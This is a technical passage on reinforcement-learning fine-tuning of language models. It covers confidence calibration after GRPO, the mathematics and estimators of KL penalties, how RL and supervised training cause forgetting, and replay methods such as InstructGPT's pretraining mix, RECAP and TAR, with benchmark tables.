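
Confidence is a less obvious output of the text head. It can be a number the model writes after its answer, or one researchers calculate from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual reward doesn't measure calibration, since a right answer gets 1 whether the model was 60% or 99% confident.

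Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and found that its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They used several measures of calibration:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy.
- Positive calibration error (PCE) covers only the groups whose confidence is too high. The published values are often larger than the ECE, so they appear to be averages over those groups alone.
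- AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to a coin toss.

The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before RL | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated by the model, before RL | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
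| Stated by the model, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. When token probabilities were used to measure confidence, overconfidence became more severe where it occurred, but overall error fell because the policy answered more questions correctly. Stated confidence improved on both error measures but became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

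Ma and colleagues argue that the reward encourages overconfidence, because a policy can maximize it by putting all its probability on one correct answer. But dividing the probability among several correct answers would earn the same reward, so the objective permits this certainty without requiring it.

They also argue that improving accuracy conflicts with correcting overconfidence. If the policy's confident answers are right more often than its other answers, making right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, while a calibration loss pushes an overconfident policy toward lower confidence. But the derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. When accuracy rises during training, the gap between accuracy and confidence can close without confidence falling.

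### Separate objectives or separate weights

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), Ma and colleagues' remedy, makes the policy state its confidence after each answer and gives the two parts different rewards. The reasoning and answer receive the usual reward for correctness. The confidence receives a reward that is higher the closer it is to a target:

target = λ × (share of the group's answers that are right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is right, otherwise 0)

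For example, if three of eight answers are right and λ is 0.5, the target is about 0.69 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. The group's share of right answers makes the target less noisy, while the individual result keeps it higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Each advantage applies only to its own tokens, so the confidence reward doesn't directly change the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

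In Ma and colleagues' tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as GRPO, with an ECE of 0.128. Without separate objectives, accuracy was 57.3% and the ECE was 0.258. Both objectives still update the same backbone and text head, so one can affect the other through the shared weights.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal). A detached head, a small four-layer network, reads the final hidden states of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. It learns from the answers the policy writes during RL.

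They compared CoCal with DCPO and with RLCR, an earlier method that gives the whole output a combined reward for correctness and calibration. The table shows the three methods' results on the same five benchmarks with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
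| Companion trained after RL | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |

DCPO was 5.0 points less accurate than CoCal here, although Ma and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy relative to GRPO. Much of this gap comes from asking the model to state its confidence, which alone lowered the GRPO policy's accuracy from 63.8% to 60.2%. Compared with the GRPO policy given the same request, DCPO was only 1.4 points less accurate and RLCR was 6.3 points less accurate.

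CoCal's advantage was larger on factual questions, which it was not trained on. One version had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.176 for a similar companion trained after RL, 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. Learning from the whole RL run may help because the early policy makes more mistakes. It also avoids the 14 hours of computing needed to generate new answers afterwards.

Ni and colleagues also trained companions on answers from one stage of RL and tested them on the policy from another. AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893, so even as the policy changed, information about correctness remained readable in much the same way. The companions transferred less reliably to later RLCR policies, possibly because RLCR's extra reasoning about confidence had changed the hidden states more.

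A companion needs access to those hidden states, which companies selling model access often don't provide. It also leaves the text head unchanged, so the policy can still write that it is certain of an answer that the companion gives a low score.

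## KL penalties and what they hold in place

Translation, coding and stated confidence share the text head with the rewarded skill, so preserving them requires constraining the text head's probabilities. The usual choice is a KL penalty against a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model made before RL. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for the penalty: a policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

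### The penalized objective and its optimum

For a prompt x and an answer y, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, writing out the divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(y)[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The reward r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

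J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z

Z doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

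Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the weights exp(reward/β) are e² ≈ 7.39 and 1, so the better token gets a probability of 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.881. The divergence from the reference is 0.328 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.164. At β = 0.1, the weights are e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 and 1, and the better token gets more than 0.9999. Because the reference model gives both tokens equal probability, the divergence can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The penalty at this β therefore can't exceed 0.07, while the rewards differ by 1.

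Coefficients in practice are often smaller still. If answers are simply right or wrong, the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, which multiplies the odds by about 485 million. Even if the reference model gave right answers a total probability of one in a million, the optimum would raise it to 0.998. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so this is only a rough guide to its behaviour.)

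A small KL penalty hardly limits which policies training can reach, though it may still affect how fast training reaches them. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, tried a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 to stop the model from producing repetitive nonsense. The reward levelled off, so the developers dropped the penalty and limited the size of each gradient instead.

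### Direction and sampled estimates

The policy is the first argument of this divergence, so it averages over the policy's own answers. RL already generates those answers, so the only extra computation is running the reference model on them.

With this order, the penalty is small when the policy abandons something the reference model did only occasionally. If the policy drops a method that 1% of the reference model's answers used, and keeps the other answers in the same proportions, the divergence is only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. Putting the reference first would make the divergence infinite, as in the "yes" and "no" example, but estimating it directly requires answers from the reference model.

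The training code can't sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. The simplest estimate is ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) for each token. In the example with β = 0.5, this is 0.566 for the better token and −1.434 for the other, and the average over the policy's samples is 0.328. A common alternative, e^u − u − 1 with u = ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y), is never negative. It gives 0.134 and 1.761 for the same two tokens, and its average is also 0.328.

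How the code uses the estimate can change the direction of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* adds the second estimate directly to the loss. Differentiating it with the sampled tokens held fixed gives

(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)) ∇ln π(y)

The first part averages to zero over the policy's own samples. In the second part, the ratio turns the average over the policy into an average over the reference model, leaving −E_ref[∇ln π(y)], which is the gradient of KL(ref ‖ π). The logged value therefore estimates KL(π ‖ ref), while training updates the weights using the gradient of KL(ref ‖ π). Subtracting the simple log-ratio from the reward avoids this mismatch.

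### Distance from the original model and forgetting

The case for keeping the policy close to its reference rests largely on an experiment that didn't use a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL and supervised fine-tuning on four new tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained OpenVLA, the robot model, to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six general benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

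They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with supervised training, most sharply in the mathematics experiment. The supervised learning rates ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, which partly answers Joshi and colleagues' objection that a single badly chosen rate can exaggerate forgetting.

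Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task to find out what predicted the losses. A three-layer network first learned to classify images of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many output distributions were equally accurate. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

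A quadratic function of KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), where π₀ is the original network and π is the trained one. The same curve fitted both RL and supervised training. Using KL(π ‖ π₀) instead gave an R² of 0.93. Predicting forgetting from changes in the weights gave an R² of at most 0.58, and predicting it from changes in the hidden activations gave at most 0.55. In the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71.

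An oracle experiment tested whether distance from the original network mattered more than the training method. For each digit, researchers calculated the distribution closest to the original network's that gave probability only to correct labels, then used it for supervised training. This distribution keeps the original proportions among the correct labels. For example, if the network gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04, the closest correct distribution for an even digit gives each even label 0.2. Its KL divergence from the original, with the new distribution first, is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. Always answering "0" would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.16) ≈ 1.83.

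Supervised training on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL. Training a new network on an RL-trained network's outputs gave about the same trade-off as RL. At least in the small network, the distribution it learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

### The disputed correlation

Chen and colleagues measured the same divergence in their smaller Llama and Qwen models and found a correlation of only 0.52 with the drop on other tasks. For a straight line, that is an R² of 0.27, so the gap is even wider than it looks.

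Much of it seems to come from combining tasks whose divergences are on different scales. Divergences ranged from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown, the arithmetic task, but never exceeded 62 on IFEval and MMLU. A Countdown run could therefore have a larger divergence than an MMLU run and still forget less. When calculated separately for each task from the published values, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though each figure is based on only six runs.

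The relation also distinguishes RL from supervised training better than it ranks supervised runs. Chen and colleagues' results include six pairs of supervised runs that differ only in whether the answers came from the model itself or from a larger one. The run with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six pairs. When the Llama model learned MMLU, for instance, training on its own answers caused more forgetting, as described earlier, but a smaller divergence (39 against 48).

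Measurement error may explain some of this, since Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples. But the relation between divergence and forgetting was also inconsistent in another study. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared several ways of teaching new facts to a Qwen and a Llama model. On one set of facts, a larger divergence went with more forgetting. On a biomedical set, divergence often correlated negatively with forgetting on IFEval, although each correlation came from only six runs.

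The evidence supports the rule of thumb that, for a single model and task, a run that moves much further from the original model usually forgets more. It doesn't support using the divergence to compare different tasks or to choose between two supervised runs of similar size. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task damages performance on old ones.

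### Staying close without a penalty

None of the RL runs on language models or robots in *RL's Razor* had an explicit KL penalty. The policy stayed close to its starting point because it learned from its own answers.

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, each update moves the policy towards its own distribution with the wrong answers removed. As in the oracle example, this is the always-right distribution closest to the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these updates leads to the always-right policy closest to the original. The proof requires a family of distributions with a convenient geometry, which neural networks do not generally have, so for real models it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result.

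Adding a KL penalty may change little, partly because on-policy RL without one tends towards the distribution that the penalized optimum π* approaches as β goes to zero. In that distribution, wrong answers have zero probability and right answers keep their relative proportions.

An experiment on the chemistry questions separated on-policy sampling from another feature of RL, learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods:

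| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | External | No |
| SimPO | External | Yes |

The two on-policy methods moved less from the original model for the same gain in chemistry and forgot less. Wrong answers made little difference.

Removing the KL penalty rarely mattered in Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, except when Llama models were learning IFEval. But most of the GRPO runs caused little forgetting even without the penalty, so it had little to prevent.

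*APO* (2025) found a clearer benefit from the KL penalty in a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model learned visual mathematics faster at first but lost some of its earlier performance on general benchmarks, so on-policy sampling alone had not prevented all of the forgetting. The model did consistently better on those benchmarks when the penalty was added, but worse on reasoning.

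A penalty may also preserve variety. All correct answers earn the same reward, so if chance leads the policy to favour one of them, the reward doesn't restore the others. The penalty pulls the answers back towards their original proportions. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested several penalty strengths while training a model on mathematics, then gave it programming problems. The weaker penalties led to higher programming accuracy, but the strongest led to the highest coverage, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

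### The heads outside the penalty

The KL penalty is computed only from the text head's probabilities, so it sends no gradient to the weights of a value, draft or confidence head. It does send a gradient to the backbone, but that gradient only pushes the text probabilities closer to the reference.

A KL penalty may still help some heads indirectly. For example, a draft head's target changes less if the policy stays close to the reference, although the hidden states the head takes as input can change.

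A value head still needs training on new rewards, because its correct estimates change as the policy improves. A confidence head like CoCal's also reads the hidden states directly, and those states may change even if the text probabilities stay similar.

If the model writes its confidence as text, the KL penalty does apply, but it discourages corrections just as it discourages harmful changes. For example, a policy that wrote "60% sure" when it was right 60% of the time should write "80% sure" once it is right 80% of the time, but the penalty favours the old wording.

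### Prompts outside the penalty

The KL penalty covers only the prompts in the RL batches. If they are all mathematics problems, the training code never compares the policy's translations with the reference model's. Keeping the mathematics answers close to the reference model's may reduce how far the shared weights move, but it doesn't directly limit how much the translations change.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that shows which divergence would be enough. Let η_old be the expected reward on an old task, B the difference between its highest and lowest rewards, and H the maximum length of an answer in tokens. Then

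|η_old(π_old) − η_old(π)| ≤ B √(H·D/2)

Here D is the average per-token KL(π_old ‖ π), measured on the old task's prompts with the old policy's answers as context. The proof adds up the divergence over the whole answer and uses Pinsker's inequality, as did the proof of the earlier limit on lost draft acceptance.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 100 tokens, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only when D is at most 0.0002. With answers of up to 1,000 tokens, D must be ten times smaller. Actual losses can be far below the bound. A small D on the new task's prompts guarantees nothing about the old task unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

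This is consistent with the finding that divergence on the new task can predict forgetting. In the runs where the two were strongly related, large updates may have affected both tasks. A penalty on the new task can reduce the divergence measured there without reducing forgetting on other tasks as much.

Luo and colleagues tested the ordinary penalty by training visual question-answering models on five tasks in sequence: medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the tasks, measured right after each was learned and again after all five.

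| Model and method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| 4B, GRPO with penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| 2B, GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 points |
| 2B, GRPO with penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 points |

The paper concludes that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. The penalty reduced average forgetting in both models, but the smaller model also learned much less, so it had less to forget, and its final accuracy was lower than without the penalty. The larger model learned only slightly less, and its final accuracy was 3.7 points higher than without the penalty.

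Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit the divergence on old tasks without storing any old prompts. Near the old weights, that divergence is approximately

½ Σ F_k (θ_k − θ_k,old)²

where F_k measures how sensitive the old policy's probabilities are to weight k. Calculating F_k would require data from the old task. CPO instead assumes that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are the ones it is most sensitive to, and it penalizes further movement of those weights.

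On the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO's final average was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. On eleven other image benchmarks, the average was 59.5% before the training sequence, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. CPO also kept the measured divergence on the old tasks much lower, as intended.

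### Measuring the divergence on other prompts

If old prompts are available, the training code can calculate the penalty on them directly. Each step then uses a batch of new prompts for the reward and a batch of old prompts for the penalty. The old prompts could be general text or questions that exercise a particular skill.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the second option. Three Qwen3 models first learned mathematics, then were trained with RL on general conversation, with mathematics prompts used only for the KL penalty. The reference model had answered each of these prompts correctly at least once.

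Each cell in the table gives the mathematics score first, then the chat score. A mathematics score of 100 means the model kept all of its earlier performance, and 0 means it lost as much as it did when trained without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means it improved as much as it did without a penalty.

| Penalty on mathematics prompts | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
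| Policy first | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Reference first | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

The order of the policy and the reference in the KL divergence mattered much more for the two larger models. With the policy first, the largest model lost over four times as much mathematical ability as it did without a penalty. With the reference first, the penalty prevented about half of the loss seen without a penalty in that model and almost three quarters in the others, and chat performance was only slightly lower.

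CoKL, the paper's own method, also puts the reference first but compares only the proportions among right answers. An ordinary penalty also penalizes changes in the proportions among wrong answers and in the total probability of being right, even when that probability improves. CoKL allows both to change. It did best overall, though in mathematics it was only slightly better than the ordinary penalty with the reference first.

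The protected skill in these experiments was one that the developers had identified in advance and could check automatically. The experiments don't show how well a penalty on a broad sample of text would protect skills nobody had listed. CoKL in particular needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A simpler version of CoKL trained the model on the reference model's stored correct answers, without the term that corrects for their total probability. It prevented 74%, 73% and 43% of the loss in mathematics performance, nearly the same as CoKL. Most of the protection therefore came from continuing to train on old prompts and answers, which is a form of replay.

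## Mixing earlier data into reinforcement learning

Replay mixes earlier data into the batches for the new task, which keeps an old skill in the training objective. Unlike a KL penalty on the new task's prompts, replay can cover situations that the new task never produces. But engineers have to keep or recreate the earlier data, decide how much of it to use, and do extra training.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

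OpenAI used replay when developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then used PPO to maximize the score from a model of human preferences. People preferred the new answers, but performance fell on several public tests, including SQuADv2, a set of questions about passages, and DROP, whose questions also require some reasoning about a passage's details.

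To recover these skills, they added a supervised term on GPT-3's pretraining text:

J = E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + γ E_text[ln π(t)]

The first part is the KL-penalized reward, with β = 0.02. In the second part, t is a passage from the pretraining data and γ is 27.8. γ alone doesn't show how strongly the pretraining data affects the weights, because the effect also depends on the magnitudes of the two gradients.

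For every RL episode (one prompt and one answer), the training code processed eight pretraining examples, or about two million over the whole run. This doubled the training time. With four examples per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training even though it was part of the objective. Using 32 looked better in early tests but made training several times slower.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Some prompts included a few solved examples.

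| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay recovered most of the losses, except on DROP without examples. RL may not have caused most of that loss, since a model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8. (That model is not the exact starting point for RL, which began from a shorter supervised run that already included 10% pretraining text.)

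Replay hardly changed how much people liked the answers, but it could bring back old faults as well as old skills. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common myths, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true answers to 31% of questions. PPO raised this to 55%, but PPO with pretraining text scored only 30%. The largest model kept most of its improvement, scoring 71% with pretraining text and 76% with PPO alone.

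Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. They removed the pretraining term from the smallest model, used the original GPT-3 as the reference and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, performance on both recovered at any γ of at least 20.

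A likely reason is that the KL penalty was computed on customers' prompts, and only 2.6% of the prompts that contractors categorized were questions about a supplied text. The direction of the divergence may also matter. Maximizing E_text[ln π(t)] is the same as minimizing KL(text ‖ π), which equals −E_text[ln π(t)] plus a constant. This divergence puts the old distribution first, the order that worked better in the experiments on protecting mathematics.

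The KL penalty was still useful alongside replay. People rated the answers poorly without the penalty, and the best value for its coefficient, β, was between 0.01 and 0.02.

Alibaba's first Qwen chat models used the same method. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) warn in *Qwen Technical Report* that too large a coefficient on the pretraining gradient considerably impedes learning from the reward model, while too small a one barely reduces the losses. They also found that replay needs far more pretraining data than PPO data.

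Unlike OpenAI, Bai and colleagues found the KL penalty sufficient for tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though not for code or mathematics. They limit this finding to the reward model they used, which may explain why their result differs from OpenAI's.

### Old text, old rewards and old decisions

Replay can use old material in three ways:

- A supervised loss on old text, as in InstructGPT, needs no reward. It pulls the policy towards whatever the text contains, including its errors.
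- Old tasks with their own rewards let the policy write new answers to old prompts, as in the ReMind review queue. The policy can keep improving at those tasks, but each one needs a way to score answers.
- Imitation of the earlier policy on old states makes the new policy match its predecessor's choices in stored situations. This works without a reward but also preserves the predecessor's mistakes.

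*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied imitation in agents that already knew how to play the later parts of a game. When such an agent trains on the whole game, it at first sees only the opening, and it may forget how to play the later parts before it reaches them.

They compared two anchors with the same divergence but different states:

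L_old = E[KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))], with s from stored old states

L_current = E[KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))], with s from the new policy's own play

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had first learned the rooms from Room 7 onwards. During ordinary training on the whole game, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room again, but never returned to its original level. With old-state imitation, the success rate stayed close to its original level throughout.

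In a similar case, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push another object around a wall, but had previously learned only the last two tasks. With old-state imitation, it completed the whole sequence 80% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. Current-state imitation failed completely on both the robot sequence and Montezuma's Revenge, because it made the new policy copy the old policy in situations the old one had never learned to handle.

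The order was reversed in NetHack, a dungeon game. The old policy had learned from 115 billion moves by a rule-based program and was fairly competent at the start of the game too. It scored about 5,000 points, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score. Old-state imitation raised the score above the old policy's, but current-state imitation did best, with more than 10,000 points.

Even in NetHack, current-state imitation did poorly at preserving one skill, solving a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. The agent didn't reach the puzzle early in training, so there were no current states on which to imitate the old solution. Old-state imitation kept training the agent on that solution in the meantime.

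This comparison isolates the effect of the states better than OpenAI's test of a stronger KL penalty, which changed both the text and the loss. It suggests using old states when the new task begins in unfamiliar states, and current states when the old policy is already a good guide in them. Wołczyk and colleagues anchored only the policy, not the value function. Their networks had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

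### Fixed and changing weights

With several old tasks, engineers must decide how much each should count. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, adjust these weights during training. Their method, RECAP, computes two numbers for each objective from its loss over two successive windows of training steps:

c = average loss in the earlier window / average loss in the later window

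i = standard deviation over both windows / sum of the two averages

The ratio c is above 1 when the loss is falling, and i is large when it fluctuates. With K objectives, the weight of objective k is

λ_k = K exp((c_k + i_k)/T) / Σ_j exp((c_j + i_j)/T)

where T is 5. An objective therefore gets less weight once its loss stops changing. For example, the policy quickly learns to put its answer in the required format, after which the format reward matters less.

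The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on visual reasoning. The replayed data covered finding objects and reading text in images. LISA tests segmentation (marking the part of an image that matches a description), OCRBench v2 tests reading text, and the other two tests in the table measure reasoning.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
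|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Replay with equal weights restored segmentation but lost more than four points on MathVerse. Adding a KL penalty lowered reasoning performance further and did not improve segmentation. RECAP kept the full gain in reasoning and improved segmentation.

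Not every visual skill needed protection. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, training on reasoning alone raised the score from 50.8 to 62.5, while replay with equal weights reached only 54.1.

RECAP's large benefit is surprising because its weights differ very little. After 100 steps, most values of c were near 1, while i was about 0.3 for the reasoning reward and near 0 for the format reward. The formula therefore gives reasoning only exp(0.3/5) ≈ 1.06 times as much weight as format. These small differences could add up over a run, but ruling out chance would require repeated runs.

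The formula can also give an old skill slightly less weight as the network forgets it. If the loss on that skill rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.6, c falls to 0.83 and i adds only about 0.06, so the skill scores lower than one whose loss hasn't changed.

In a smaller experiment, every task had an automatically computed reward. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% across six tests with equal weights and 55.6% with RECAP. MoDoMoDo, which chooses a fixed mixture by training extra models on different proportions of the data, reached 52.9%.

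Replay can also change how the model performs the new task. During training, the reasoning-only model wrote about 67 words of reasoning per question, while the RECAP model wrote about 27. The RECAP model seems to have learned to write less from the replayed tasks, which didn't require long explanations.

Developers of released models have also combined rewards for several kinds of task. Phan and colleagues compared image models trained for reasoning with the models they came from on six tests of other skills. Most did worse than their originals, but MiMo-VL-7B-RL stayed close to its supervised version, possibly because its training also rewarded skills beyond mathematics and reasoning. Its developers haven't disclosed how they sampled or weighted the tasks.

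### How much of the old behaviour remains

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show why even a little replay can make a large difference in supervised training. The model's outputs fall into two groups, or modes. It produces the old mode with probability a and the new mode with probability 1 − a. It already represents both modes perfectly, and training can change only a.

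Suppose the modes don't overlap and all the training examples are new. The model gives each example 1 − a times the probability it would have if the model produced only the new mode. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy loss is therefore

L(a) = −ln(1 − a)

This is 0.69 at a = 0.5, 0.11 at a = 0.1 and 0 at a = 0. Training drives the old mode's weight to zero, although the examples contain no evidence that the old outputs are wrong.

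If a share λ of the training examples comes from the old mode, the loss becomes

L(a) = −λ ln a − (1 − λ) ln(1 − a)

Its derivative, −λ/a + (1 − λ)/(1 − a), is zero at a = λ. With 10% replay, the model ends up producing the old mode 10% of the time, whether it initially produced that mode 50% or 1% of the time. This also holds when the modes overlap.

Prompts usually tell a real language model which task to perform, so a model trained with 10% translation data can translate more than 10% of the time when asked to. The result applies more directly to different ways of answering the same prompt. It also doesn't cover damage through a shared backbone, because only the mixing weight can change.

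For on-policy RL, the paper analyses KL(model ‖ target), where the target includes a share α of the old mode. With exact gradients, the best solution keeps exactly that share, and replay isn't needed. This assumes that the target gives the old mode substantial weight. If the reward is higher for the new mode and the KL penalty is weak, the target may contain almost none of the old one.

### How a rare method disappears

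Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. If the old mode has probability a, a batch of N independent samples misses it with probability (1 − a)^N. For a = 0.01 and N = 64, this is 53%, so about half of the updates use no samples from the old mode.

Replay can fix this without changing the objective. Suppose each sample comes from stored old outputs with probability 0.1 and from the policy otherwise. The chance that all 64 samples miss the old mode falls to (0.9 × 0.99)^64, or about 0.06%. To correct for the extra old samples, the training code weights each sample by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the mixture. This weight never exceeds 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, so no single sample can dominate the update. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that, with this weighting, the average gradient is the same as without replay.

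Chance can also make a common method rare. Suppose a policy is equally likely to solve a problem by algebra or by drawing a diagram. If a GRPO group contains three correct answers by algebra and one by diagram, all four get the same advantage, but algebra gets three times as many updates. Algebra is then more likely in the next group. Another run might drift towards diagrams, but balance across many runs doesn't keep both methods common in a single run.

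Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated reinforcement learning with a policy that chose among 300 possible answers. Two sets of 20 answers each represented two equally good methods, which started with the same probability. These probabilities drifted apart during training, generally faster with groups of 8 sampled answers than with groups of 32. They stayed equal when training used exact gradients.

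In 832 of 900 simulations with various initial probabilities and a KL penalty, one method's expected number of samples per group fell below one within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those methods returned to one expected sample within the next 200 updates.

In a real network, a rare method might recover more easily, because rewarding similar answers elsewhere can raise its probability through shared weights. The simulation had no shared weights, so it couldn't include this effect.

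### Replaying what the policy has come to disfavour

Li and colleagues propose targeted adaptive replay (TAR), which stores correct answers from the original model and trains on them only when the policy has become less likely to write them. Before RL, the original model answers each training question 128 times. A program discards the wrong answers and keeps up to three correct ones that differ as much as possible in meaning.

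During RL, TAR compares the probability of each stored token under the current policy, π, with its probability under the original model, π_base. The token's weight is

w_t = max(1 − π(token)/π_base(token), 0)

A token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 gets a weight of 0.6, and one that has become more likely gets 0. A second weight, g, applies the same formula to the whole answer, using the geometric mean of its tokens' probability ratios. The replay loss for one answer is then

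L = g · Σ w_t(−ln π(token)) / Σ w_t

TAR adds this loss, averaged over a batch of stored answers, to the GRPO objective. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Diversity is the share of distinct equations among all the equations in eight answers.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.482 |
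| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.401 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 37.6% | 59.3% | 0.439 |
| TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.435 |
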